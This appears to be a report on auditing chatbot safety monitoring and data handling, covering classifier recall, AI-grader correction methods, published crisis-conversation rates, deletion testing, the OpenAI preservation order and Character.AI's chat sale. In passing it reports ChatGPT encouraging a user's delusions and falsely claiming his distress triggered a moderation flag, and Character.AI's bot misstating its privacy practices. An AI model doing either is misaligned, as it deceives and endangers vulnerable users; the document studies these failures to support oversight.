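Misses make up 3,000 of the 9,938,075 unflagged conversations, or about 1 in 3,300, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about three. If the auditor finds exactly three, scaling up to the whole month gives an estimate of about 3,000 misses and a recall of 80%, which happens to be correct.

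The auditor can't be confident of this estimate, because chance has a large effect on such a small count. At 95% confidence, finding three misses is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 per sample, which corresponds to about 600 to 8,700 misses in the month and a recall of 58% to 95%. Even if the long-run average were three, about one sample in 20 would contain no misses, and a careless reader might conclude that the classifier catches everything.

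A sample of 100,000 would contain about 30 misses and narrow the range to between 74% and 86%. Reading it would take one person more than a year and a half, and would expose ten times as many private conversations.

### Sampling by score

An auditor can make the reading more efficient by using the classifier's scores to divide the unflagged conversations into groups and sampling each group separately, which is called stratification. Suppose the service flags conversations that score above 0.80. About 98,000 of the unflagged conversations score between 0.50 and 0.80, and they contain 2,400 of the 3,000 misses. The other 9.84 million score lower and contain the remaining 600. The auditor doesn't know this distribution but can reasonably expect many of the misses to lie just below the threshold.

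Suppose the auditor reads 5,000 conversations from each group. The sample from the group near the threshold will contain about 122 misses, enough to estimate that the whole group contains between 2,000 and 2,800. The sample from the low-score group will probably contain none. By a common rule of thumb, if a sample contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the sample size. Here that is 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%. The low-score group has 9.84 million conversations, so it could still contain up to about 5,900 misses, almost twice as many as the whole service really has.

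| Unflagged conversations read | Likely result | Range for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 3 misses | 58% to 95% |
| 5,000 near the threshold and 5,000 with low scores | 122 and 0 misses | 58% to 86% |
| 100,000 at random | 30 misses | 74% to 86% |
| 5,000 near the threshold and 50,000 with low scores | 122 and 3 misses | 73% to 85% |

With 10,000 readings, stratification lowers the top of the range but leaves the bottom unchanged, so the auditor can now rule out an excellent classifier but not a poor one. Raising the bottom takes a much larger sample of low-score conversations, although a stratified sample of 55,000 readings still does about as well as a random sample of 100,000.

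Auditors who check only high-scoring outputs can't measure how many harmful ones the classifier missed. *Disclosed Human-Capital Disruption and Firm-Specific Risk* (2026), a study of company disclosures, used a first screen that kept about 173,000 excerpts and discarded about 1.66 million. The researchers estimated the miss rate in separate score ranges of the discarded excerpts and concluded that the screen's recall was only about 73%. Their separate check of the final classifier couldn't reveal this loss, because it covered only excerpts that had passed the screen. A chatbot operator that runs a quick classifier first and a better one second would overlook the same kind of loss if it tested only the second.

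### Adding a second detector

An auditor can also look for misses with a second detector, such as another company's classifier or a search for phrases that crisis counselors recognize. Suppose the second detector flags conversations across the whole service, and human readers confirm that 6,000 of them are harmful. The operator's classifier had flagged 4,800 of those, or 80%. If the two detectors make their mistakes independently, 80% is an estimate of the classifier's recall, based on thousands of cases instead of three.

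Detectors tend to catch the same conversations, which makes the classifier's recall look too high. Suppose 10,000 of the 15,000 harmful conversations are explicit and 5,000 are veiled. The operator's classifier catches 98% of the explicit ones and 44% of the veiled ones, or 80% overall. The second detector catches half of the explicit ones and a tenth of the veiled ones, 5,500 in all. The classifier will have flagged about 5,120 of those, so its recall appears to be 93%. The auditor would conclude that the classifier missed about 900 harmful conversations, when it missed 3,000.

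The overlap is therefore more likely to overstate the classifier's recall than to understate it. But confirmed misses also set an upper bound on recall, whether or not the two detectors are independent. If the classifier caught 12,000 harmful conversations and the second detector finds 1,200 that it missed, recall can't be above 12,000 out of 13,200, or 91%. To set a lower bound, the auditor still has to read conversations that neither detector flagged.

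*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) selects mental-health conversations from a set of health conversations that OpenAI published. An AI model screened the set first. Three licensed clinicians then reviewed every conversation it had marked as relevant or borderline, mixed with 150 it had rejected, without knowing which were which. If they judged more than 5% of the rejected ones relevant, a second AI screen, designed to catch the kinds of conversation the first had missed, searched the rest. The blinding is worth copying, but the hypothetical service would need a larger sample and a lower threshold. A sample of 150 of its unflagged conversations would include a missed case only about once in 22 attempts, and a 5% miss rate among unflagged conversations would mean almost 500,000 missed cases.

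Users can also supply known cases. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analyzed more than a million words of ChatGPT conversation with permission from Allan Brooks, a user whose delusions the chatbot had encouraged for nearly a month. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages. ChatGPT had told Brooks that his distress automatically triggered an internal moderation flag, a claim Adler counts among its false promises. An auditor could check the operator's logs to see whether such a conversation was flagged or acted on at the time. Donated conversations can't be used to estimate overall recall, though, because people who donate them have usually realized that something went wrong.

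### Correcting a raw flag rate

The raw flag rate is a misleading estimate of prevalence, although using it would spare an operator all this reading. The hypothetical service flags 0.62% of conversations, about four times the true prevalence. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and researchers who use AI models as graders have recently started using it.

Flags come from two sources. The classifier catches some harmful conversations, which contribute recall × prevalence to the flag rate. It also wrongly flags some harmless ones, which contribute the false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence). Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, or the share of harmless conversations that the software correctly leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) adds the two contributions together and solves for prevalence:

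prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the hypothetical service, the numerator is 0.0061925 + 0.995 − 1, or 0.0011925. The denominator is 0.8 + 0.995 − 1, or 0.795. The result is 0.0015, the correct prevalence of 0.15%.

The formula is exact, but for rare harms it is extremely sensitive to specificity. If the operator assumes a specificity of 99.4% when the truth is 99.5%, the estimate drops from 0.15% to about 0.02%. If it assumes 99.6%, the estimate rises to 0.28%. At 99.3% the estimate is negative, so the operator can at least tell that something is wrong. Even a large test may not measure specificity precisely enough. An auditor who checks 10,000 harmless conversations and finds 50 false flags can be confident only that the false-positive rate is between 0.37% and 0.66%. The estimated prevalence is 0.31% at the lower end of that range and negative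 at the upper end.

Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies the correction to an AI grader that checks whether recommended products exist in a catalog. For a film catalog, the specificity estimate depended on only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

An auditor who can read flagged conversations can estimate prevalence more reliably. Multiplying the flag rate by precision gives the share of all conversations that are both harmful and flagged, here 0.12%. Dividing that share by the recall of 80% gives a prevalence of 0.15%. If recall were known, the sample of 1,000 flags described earlier would put prevalence between about 0.13% and 0.17%. Recall usually isn't known, and if it is anywhere from 58% to 95%, prevalence could be between 0.13% and 0.21%. That range is still far narrower than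 the one from the correction, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from recall, so estimating recall deserves more of the auditor's time.

### When human graders disagree

These calculations assume that the human reader's verdicts are correct. Suppose a reader wrongly judges only 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations to be harmful. In the sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations, this reader would mark about ten harmless conversations as harmful, along with the three that really are. The auditor would then estimate recall at 48% instead of 80%.

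A second person should check the 13 reported misses mixed with conversations that the first reader passed as harmless, and should grade them all without seeing the first verdicts. If the second person checked only the reported misses, they could remove misses from the list but never add any, so the estimate of recall could only rise. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) documents the same problem. The researchers compared a human's labels with a classifier's on 98 outputs from AI models. Agreement measured by Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.713. They then rechecked the 13 disputed items and changed ten labels, all in the classifier's favor, which raised kappa to 0.936. The researchers themselves say that the second figure is not evidence of reliability, because agreement could only go up.

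Human reviewers can also make errors because of how outputs are displayed. In the same study, the software cut each output off at 2,400 characters before showing it to the human reviewer, and in one case the relevant passage began at character 2,585. A reviewer who sees only the first part of a long chat could likewise miss a disclosure near the end. In the study of recommendations, the labeling form showed the AI grader's verdict, which the researchers acknowledge pulls human labels toward that verdict.

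High agreement on rare harms can be nearly meaningless. Suppose two graders read the same 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, and each finds 15 harmful ones, but only ten are the same. They agree on 99.9% of the conversations, yet prevalence is 0.10% if the audit counts only the cases both found and 0.20% if it counts every case either found. Kappa is 0.67, which describes their agreement better, but kappa also behaves oddly when nearly all the labels are the same. *HealthBench-Psych* uses Gwet's AC1 instead for that reason. The simplest solution is to publish the four counts (harmful according to both graders, only the first, only the second, or neither) so that readers can calculate any measure they prefer.

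Clinicians also disagree with each other. Those who reviewed ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Deciding whether a user is at risk is a different task and may be easier or harder.

### AI graders and how to correct them

An AI grader could read all 9.9 million unflagged conversations, which no team of people will do, but even a small error rate would produce many false reports. If it wrongly judged 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations harmful, it would flag about 9,900 harmless conversations and at most 3,000 harmful ones that the monitoring had missed.

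A grader can also miss most of the defects it is meant to find. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI grader that checked conversations in which other AI systems carried out transactions for customers. Its recall was about 20%. The researchers calculate that, at this recall, a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate between 29% and 56%, and a reported rate near zero gives no information about the true rate. They call this calculation illustrative, partly because they measured recall per type of defect but the defect rate per turn of conversation. An operator would create the same mismatch by using a grader's recall on single messages to correct a count of whole conversations.

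Current methods use a smaller set of human labels to correct an AI grader's estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the Rogan-Gladen formula, adds a confidence interval, and proposes choosing the human-labeled examples in a way that narrows the interval. For a harm as rare as the one in the hypothetical service, the human-labeled set should contain more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the grader's specificity.

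The human labels have their own sampling error, and a good interval includes it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs that people had also labeled, the model found 61 of the 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of the 94 others. The researchers calculated an interval by redrawing the papers at random 10,000 times and varying the grader's two accuracy rates each time. They also warn that the correction assumes these rates hold across all 65,704 pairs. Without further checks, a grader this good would be useless for measuring rare harm, because its three errors in 94 amount to a false-positive rate of about 3%, some 20 times the prevalence in the hypothetical service.

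The main alternative is PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares with Rogan-Gladen. It starts from the human labels and uses the AI grader only to adjust them:

estimate = human rate in the labeled sample + λ × (AI rate in the full set − AI rate in the labeled sample)

Suppose people read 10,000 random conversations and find 15 harmful ones, a rate of 0.15%. The AI flags 0.62% of that sample and 0.65% of the full set, so the sample was probably a little less harmful than the service as a whole. The weight λ depends on how closely the AI's verdicts follow the human ones. A grader with the same error rates as the hypothetical classifier would get a weight of about 0.19, which would raise the estimate to 0.156%.

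PPI++ doesn't need a separate estimate of specificity, so it avoids the large swings of Rogan-Gladen estimates. But it can't make up for having only 15 human-confirmed cases, which are compatible with a prevalence anywhere from 0.08% to 0.25%. Because the grader is so imprecise, PPI++ narrows this range by only about 8%. An auditor can in principle reuse a Rogan-Gladen calibration on another chatbot if the grader's error rates stay the same, but PPI++ needs human labels for each chatbot.

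A corrected total can be right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. The AI grader of recommendations made eight false positives and 16 false negatives. Because eight of these errors in each direction canceled out, its overall rate was only four percentage points too low. That is tolerable in a statistic, but when a monitoring system alerts parents, eight false alerts don't make up for eight children it misses.

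### Differences between languages and ages

A classifier can have high overall recall and still perform badly for some groups. Suppose 90% of the service's conversations are in English, where recall is 85%, and the other 10% are in languages where recall is 35%. If harm is equally common in every language, overall recall is 80%, but the classifier misses 975 of the 1,500 harmful conversations in other languages. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain, on average, only one of those 975, so the auditor has to sample each large language group separately.

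Applying a correction measured in English to another language can also cause large errors. If the false-positive rate in Portuguese is 1% and an analyst uses the English rate of 0.5%, the Rogan-Gladen estimate for Portuguese is 0.78% when the true prevalence is 0.15%. The operator might then report a mental-health crisis in Brazil because of a classifier error.

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), the accuracy of an AI classifier that sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use ranged from 84% in Nigeria to 94% in India. With about 50 labeled conversations per country, a gap of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance. These categories are also probably easier to recognize than veiled distress. A second classifier had a category for conversations in which users mainly express something. It found 78% of these conversations, but only 35% of those it assigned to the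 category belonged there, so its count in that sample was more than twice the true number.

Reviewers also need to understand the language of the conversations they grade. *HealthBench-Psych* gave its clinicians machine translations of non-English conversations, which is practical but could lose the slang or understatement that makes a message worrying. An auditor could have native speakers grade some of the originals and check how often their grades differ from those based on the translations.

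Age is harder to handle because the operator often doesn't know it. Teenagers who register as adults count as adults in the operator's statistics, so its recall figure for teenagers leaves out some of the teenagers it protects least. The Youth AI Safety Institute's article on ChatGPT for Teens lists what remains unknown, including how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age or aren't logged in, and how often its systems fail to send alerts when they should. To measure how often alerts are missed, an auditor would need a sample of unflagged conversations from linked teen accounts.

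### The figures operators have published

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that this meant 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. It doesn't give a new percentage, but if the 2025 estimate still held, about 1.35 million people a week would be having such conversations.

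*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study at Anthropic, used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, for ones that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. It also rated how vulnerable each user seemed. About 1 conversation in 300 reached the "severe" level of vulnerability, which includes acute crises and imminent safety concerns.

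| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| | Messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% |
| | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| | Weekly users with possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 | Conversations with a severely vulnerable user | about 0.33% |
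| | Conversations that could severely distort a user's beliefs | 0.076% |

These figures don't show that Claude's users are in more danger than ChatGPT's, because OpenAI counts users and messages, Sharma and colleagues count conversations, and their definitions differ. Even under one definition, the rate can differ greatly depending on the unit counted. Suppose 0.15% of users are at risk and the average user has ten conversations a week. If each person at risk has one dangerous conversation that week, 0.015% of conversations are dangerous. If each has 40, about 0.6% are.

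Sharma and colleagues report more about their errors than OpenAI does. Their first screen kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe sign of what they were looking for, so their rates are probably somewhat too low. Errors by the main classifier could push the severe rates up. Its rating was within one level of the human rating over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones, rating 5% of them one level too high would inflate the severe count by half. The published confidence intervals are narrow because the sample is huge, but they account only for sampling error, not these errors. The screen also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so the study can't show how often people plan violence.

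The mix of users also affects such rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. If programmers started using Claude twice as much, the overall rate would fall without anyone being safer. Sharma and colleagues also found that the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations users submitted as feedback. They don't claim to know why, but different people may have been sending feedback.

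Other figures that operators publish are less useful for this purpose. For a 2025 study of emotional use, Anthropic randomly sampled about 4.5 million conversations and accepted its method once Claude and human labelers agreed more than 80% of the time. It found that companionship and roleplay made up less than 0.5% of conversations. False positives were therefore rare, since they can't exceed that total, but 80% agreement doesn't show how many such conversations the method missed. Anthropic also has a classifier that shows Claude users a banner with crisis resources. Its post about the banner reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk and in 86% of longer test conversations, but doesn't give the classifier's recall. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide, so a count of banners would overstate how many users are in danger.

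Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports figures OpenAI released in October 2026, which show that less than 2% of teenage users spend more than three hours on ChatGPT at a stretch. Time spent is a poor measure of risk, because a teenager can disclose a suicide plan in two minutes.

### Reproducing OpenAI's 0.15%

OpenAI says that these conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change materially. It also says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It publishes neither its recall nor its precision, and doesn't say whether it corrected the 0.15% for errors.

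Such a correction could be large, because false positives accumulate when the report counts users rather than conversations. If the software wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations and the average user had ten conversations a week, about 0.1% of users would have at least one false flag that week, which is two thirds of the published figure. If instead the software had no false positives but identified only half of the users at risk, the true share would be 0.3%.

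To reproduce the figure, an auditor would need OpenAI's taxonomy, the guide that defines the signs, and the borderline examples its graders used. The company's figure for users counts only explicit signs, while its figure for messages includes implicit ones, so a small change in the definition could change the result considerably. The auditor would also need to know which week OpenAI measured and whether it included logged-out users, temporary chats and conversations users had already deleted. Finally, the auditor would need the classifier's version and threshold, the human labels used for any correction, and access to conversations the software didn't flag.

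A purely manual check is not feasible. To estimate a share of 0.15% to within a fifth of its value, the auditor would have to read a week of conversations from about 64,000 randomly chosen users. At ten conversations per user and two minutes per conversation, that is about ten years of work for one person. A realistic check would use AI graders to find likely cases and people to confirm them, and would search a large sample of the rest for missed cases.

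Even a successful check would cover only one week. OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be comparable because its tools change. If the figure falls to 0.10%, fewer people may be in danger, or the company may have narrowed its definition. An auditor could tell which by grading the same set of old conversations under both definitions, if the company still has them.

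## Checking what is logged, kept and deleted

After a user deletes a chat, copies of it and data derived from it can remain in a dozen systems, each with its own retention period. An auditor checking a deletion promise has to find those systems first.

### The records one conversation leaves

| Record | Typical contents | Why it may outlast the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | Prompts, replies and times | Search indexes and caches hold extra copies |
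| Files | Photographs, documents, voice recordings | They often sit in a separate store with its own expiry rule |
| Account and device data | Email address, IP address, rough location, settings | The operator uses it for as long as the account exists |
| Memory entries | Facts the chatbot saved for later chats | Deleting the chat may leave them in place |
| Safety scores | Harm categories, scores, classifier version | They help the operator recognize repeat offenders |
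| Reviewer notes | A decision, reasons, sometimes a pasted excerpt | They belong to the case file |
| Backups | The whole database as it was on one night | Engineers can't easily remove a single chat |
| Vendor copies | Whatever went to a cloud host, labeling firm or help desk | Deletion depends on the vendor's contract |
| Training sets | Chat text, usually without the user's name | One file can feed several models |

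The auditor turns this general list into a data map of the particular service. The map shows what each data store contains, which software writes to it, who can open it and when its records expire. The operator usually has a written record to start from, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires most companies that handle personal data to document how they process it.

The operator wrote the inventory itself, so the auditor needs a way to find what it leaves out. The cloud provider's bill is useful because the operator pays for every database, including those its staff have forgotten. If the inventory lists 14 data stores and the provider bills for 17, the operator has to explain the other three. Payments to suppliers can similarly reveal unlisted vendors. The auditor can also send a message containing a unique phrase and search for it everywhere an hour later.

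Auditors next compare the public policy, the internal retention schedule (which tells staff how long to keep each kind of record) and the setting in the deletion software. For a hypothetical service, the comparison might produce this result.

| Store | Public policy | Retention schedule | Software setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat database | Gone within 30 days of deletion | 30 days | 30 days |
| Uploaded files | Gone within 30 days of deletion | 30 days | No expiry |
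| Safety archive | Up to 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Analytics copy | Not mentioned | Not listed | 13 months |
| Backups | Not mentioned | 35 days | 35 days |

The problem with the uploaded files is probably an engineering mistake, because the company made the right rule but nobody carried it out. The analytics copy is more worrying because apparently nobody decided how long to keep it.

The auditor needs to add up the delays, because backups can keep a chat after the live copy is deleted. If the live copy is deleted on day 30, the backup from the night before still contains the chat and doesn't expire until day 64. A promise to delete chats "permanently within 30 days" is then false for every chat, even though each system follows its schedule. The operator could shorten both periods or disclose that deletion takes up to 64 days. It could also encrypt each conversation with its own key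 and destroy the key on day 30, which would make the backup copies unreadable. The auditor would then have to check that the keys weren't backed up too.

### How long the major chatbots keep conversations

The periods below come from the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the second half of 2025. Companies revise these policies often.

| Service | Ordinary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats | Business customers |
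|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if needed for security or legal reasons, with no fixed limit | Enterprise administrators set the period |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years for users who allow training | Up to 2 years for chats, 7 years for safety scores | The five-year period doesn't apply |
| Gemini | 18 months by default; up to 72 hours if the user stops saving activity | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen | The organization's administrator sets the period |

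These retention periods are hard to rank because they start at different moments. Google's 18 months start when the conversation takes place, while OpenAI's 30 days start when the user deletes it. If a user never deletes anything, Gemini keeps chats for less time than ChatGPT does. For someone who deletes every chat immediately, Gemini can be worse, because Google stores chats its reviewers have seen separately from the user's account and keeps them even after the user deletes them. Reviewers also read chats to improve the product, so the three-year period can apply to a harmless conversation.

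Anthropic introduced its five-year retention period in August 2025, when it began asking consumers to let it train models on their chats. The longer period covers new chats and old ones that the user resumes, so reopening a conversation from 2023 can change how long Anthropic keeps it. Users who refused stayed on the 30-day rule. Anthropic also promised to leave deleted chats out of future training, but deleting a chat doesn't change models already trained on it. An auditor may therefore find two chats from the same day with expiry dates almost five years apart because of one setting. The deletion software has to apply that setting correctly for every user, including those who have changed it more than once.

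### A deletion test, step by step

To test deletion, the auditor first creates records that can be recognized later. The auditor opens ordinary consumer accounts without telling the engineers which ones, and starts chats containing details that exist nowhere else, such as a parrot called Ostrevin who is allergic to walnuts. An invented name works better than a random string because it is likely to survive if software summarizes the chat or saves it as a memory. The auditor also uploads a file to each chat, after recording the file's digital fingerprint. Some chats should be types the operator treats differently, such as temporary chats, chats with a shared link and chats the user has rated.

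Half of the marked chats are controls that the auditor never deletes. Without them, the auditor couldn't tell whether a search found nothing because the chat is gone or because the search doesn't work.

Before deleting anything, the auditor searches every store on the data map for both groups, and often has to correct the map as a result. The auditor then deletes the test chats with the buttons a user would press, because an engineer's deletion command may run different code. Deleting one chat, clearing the history and closing the account are separate functions, so each needs its own test.

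For the hypothetical service with 30-day deletion and 35-day backups, the searches might follow this timetable.

| When | Where to search | What the auditor should find |
|---|---|---|
| Just before deletion | Every store | Test chats and controls |
| An hour after deletion | The user's screen, shared links, memory entries | Controls only |
| Day 31 | Live databases, file store, safety archive, vendors | Controls only, unless an exception applies |
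| Day 66 | The oldest backup still in existence | Controls only |

Every search should use the conversation's identifier, the account number, the invented name and the file's fingerprint. A safety score may be stored with only the conversation's identifier, while a training set may contain the text about the parrot without any identifier.

To check a backup, the auditor asks engineers to restore it on an isolated machine, then runs the same searches there. Restoring a backup to the live system can also undo deletions. If the live database fails on day 40 and the operator restores a copy from day 20, chats deleted in between can reappear. A careful operator keeps a list of deletions and reapplies it after each restoration, and the auditor can ask to see this done.

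Vendors are harder to check because they may refuse to let another company's auditor search their systems. Many will send a certificate of deletion, but a deletion log showing the marked file's fingerprint and the time is better evidence. A failed attempt to retrieve the file through the operator's own connection to the vendor is also better evidence than a certificate.

If a fault leaves 1 in 100 deleted chats in storage, the auditor needs 299 test deletions for a 95% chance of catching it. Even then, deletion may work better for new accounts than for old ones whose chats are in a database from 2023. To cover the old accounts, the auditor can take the log of real deletion requests from 90 days earlier and check whether the identifiers still exist anywhere, without reading any conversations.

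### What an access request can reveal

People outside the company can't search its databases, but many can request their own data. The GDPR gives people in the EU the right to a copy of their personal data and to know why the company uses it, who receives it and how long the company plans to keep it. Companies normally have one month to answer under the GDPR and 45 days under California law, and they can extend both deadlines for difficult requests.

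A formal request can reveal more than the download button in a chatbot's settings, which usually provides the chat history and some account details. The tester should ask specifically for safety scores, reviewer notes, inferences about the user and the names of vendors. The operator may withhold some of these, for example to protect other people or trade secrets, but if it says it is withholding a safety score, the tester at least learns that scores exist.

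Testers can best use the right of access by making two requests. They create a chat containing a unique marker, such as a parrot named Ostrevin, and request a copy of all their data. They then delete the chat, wait until the promised deletion period has passed, and request another copy. If the marker appears in the second copy, the operator still has the chat and must name the exception that allows it to keep the data.

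An access request can prove that an operator kept something, but if the parrot is missing from the reply, that doesn't prove the operator deleted everything. The staff who answered may have searched only the main database, and companies often leave backups out of their searches. Records that no longer carry the user's name are a bigger gap, because the operator can reply that it can't tell which ones belong to the person asking.

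### The preservation order against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. It and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles, and they feared that people who used it to get around a paywall would delete the evidence. On May 13, 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. From then on, OpenAI kept temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts already prevented OpenAI from storing their data.

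OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. The duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI resumed deleting chats within 30 days. It kept a limited set of data from April to September 2025 in separate storage, which it said only a small legal and security team could open. An auditor can use these dates to check whether chats were deleted on time. A chat that a user deleted in June 2025 may lawfully exist for as long as the case requires, but one deleted on October 1 should have been gone by the end of the month, unless another exception covers it.

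The publishers eventually received a different set of chats. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. A chat written in 2025 and deleted that summer could therefore remain in the preserved archive without ever reaching the publishers.

On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence, ABC News reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). They accuse the company of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

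*OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives more of the publishers' allegations. The publishers first asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI negotiated the number down to 20 million, arguing that retrieving and anonymizing chats was a heavy burden. But an OpenAI engineer allegedly testified in April 2026 that the company had built a database of about 78 million anonymized conversations before the lawsuit began. The publishers also say that OpenAI deleted billions of outputs after they sued, violating an order to preserve them, and that it blacked out so much of the sample that the court called it unusable.

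If the publishers describe the testimony accurately, a data map should include stores like these 78 million conversations. Keeping them may not have broken a promise, because OpenAI's retention page has an exception for chats the company has already unlinked from an account. But a user who deleted a chat in 2023 could reasonably have believed it was gone, and an auditor who searched only by account number would have reached the same conclusion.

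In early November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). Until the case ends, the auditor has to look for both chats that OpenAI kept without a reason and chats that it deleted despite a duty to keep them.

### California's duty to keep self-harm conversations

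A statute, like a court order, can override a promise to delete data. From July 1, 2027, Adam's Law will require operators that admit children to keep certain conversations about self-harm for at least three years, according to the enacted text published by CalMatters (2026). The records must remain usable and exportable. The operator must not delete the child's account while it is linked to a preserved record, so a 15-year-old who wants to close an account may have to wait until adulthood.

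The duty starts when the operator has given notice of a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or when it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot". The quoted phrase could mean that the conversations led to the harm, or that the operator learned of the harm by reading them. Under the second reading, a letter from a bereaved parent might not trigger the duty. A cautious operator would preserve the records in either case.

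The first trigger also has a gap, because the law allows two responses and only one of them, an alert to a linked parent, is clearly a "notice". A connection to a crisis line may not be. An operator that always chooses the crisis line could argue that it needn't preserve anything until it learns that a child has come to harm. By then the child may have deleted the chats, and if the operator learns of the harm six weeks later, a service with 30-day deletion may have nothing left to preserve.

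The law sets a minimum retention period but no maximum. It covers only conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it, not the same child's chats about homework. An auditor can test whether the operator follows this distinction with one account linked to a parent's. The tester holds one conversation that triggers an alert and another about fractions, then deletes both. After the normal deletion period, the first should still exist in an archive with restricted access, and the second should be gone. If both remain, the operator is probably using the legal duty as an excuse to keep all conversations.

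Parents keep their right under California privacy law to request a child's data. That right may matter most after a child dies, when the family wants to know what the chatbot wrote.

### Lawful exceptions and broken promises

When a deleted chat turns up after its expiry date, the auditor asks the operator which exception applies and checks whether it covers that chat. The operator should be able to produce the court order, statute or safety flag, with a date and a scope, rather than refer generally to "legal reasons".

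Suppose the auditor takes 10,000 chats that users deleted 90 days ago and finds that 400 still exist. The operator attributes 310 of them to a lawsuit and 60 to safety investigations, and cannot explain the other 30. The auditor compares the 310 with the court order and finds that 40 fall outside the dates it covers. Together with the 30 unexplained chats, that makes 70 without a valid exception, or 0.7% of the sample. The auditor also needs to check that the 60 safety cases were flagged before the operator decided to keep them, because flags added after the auditor asked would not support the operator's explanation.

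A valid reason for keeping a record doesn't permit every use of it. If a chat is kept only because of a lawsuit, the access log should show lawyers and security staff opening it, not the team that trains models. Deletion should also resume when the reason for keeping the record expires. When a court lifts an order, someone has to turn deletion back on, and a company might forget to do so. The auditor can check for this by listing every hold on deletion with the date its reason expired.

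An operator can follow the law and still break a promise to its users. If it tells them "deleted chats are gone forever" and then keeps some under a court order, it has acted lawfully, but its statement was false from the start because it left out a foreseeable exception. The auditor should report the legal finding and the false statement separately. The operator can correct the statement by adding the exception to its help page.

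### Character.AI's chats in bankruptcy

All these checks depend on the company that made the promise still having the data. Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and is selling its platform along with adult users' chat histories.

Character.AI's privacy policy told users "we do not sell" personal information, according to a California attorney general's press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office found the policy "ambiguous" because it also permits a transfer of personal data if the company is sold. When users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it replied that it wouldn't share anything "unless you give the okay". The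 company may never have approved that answer, but users had good reason to rely on it, so an auditor should ask a chatbot about its own privacy rules and compare the answers with the policy.

The company had updated the policy on July 1, while it was looking for a buyer. US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data if the company's policy prohibits such transfers on the day it files for bankruptcy, so a company could weaken its policy in July, file in October and face fewer restrictions. The bankruptcy office therefore asked for a record of the earlier versions and of how the company told users about the changes. An auditor would want the same record, matched to the dates of users' chats.

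The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before Character.AI chose its $10 million offer. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract the two signed on November 16. In it, Character.AI made assurances about user consent, age checks and minors that expire when the sale closes. The contract requires a court order that lets the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", and the buyer accepts no privacy or safety rules after the sale.

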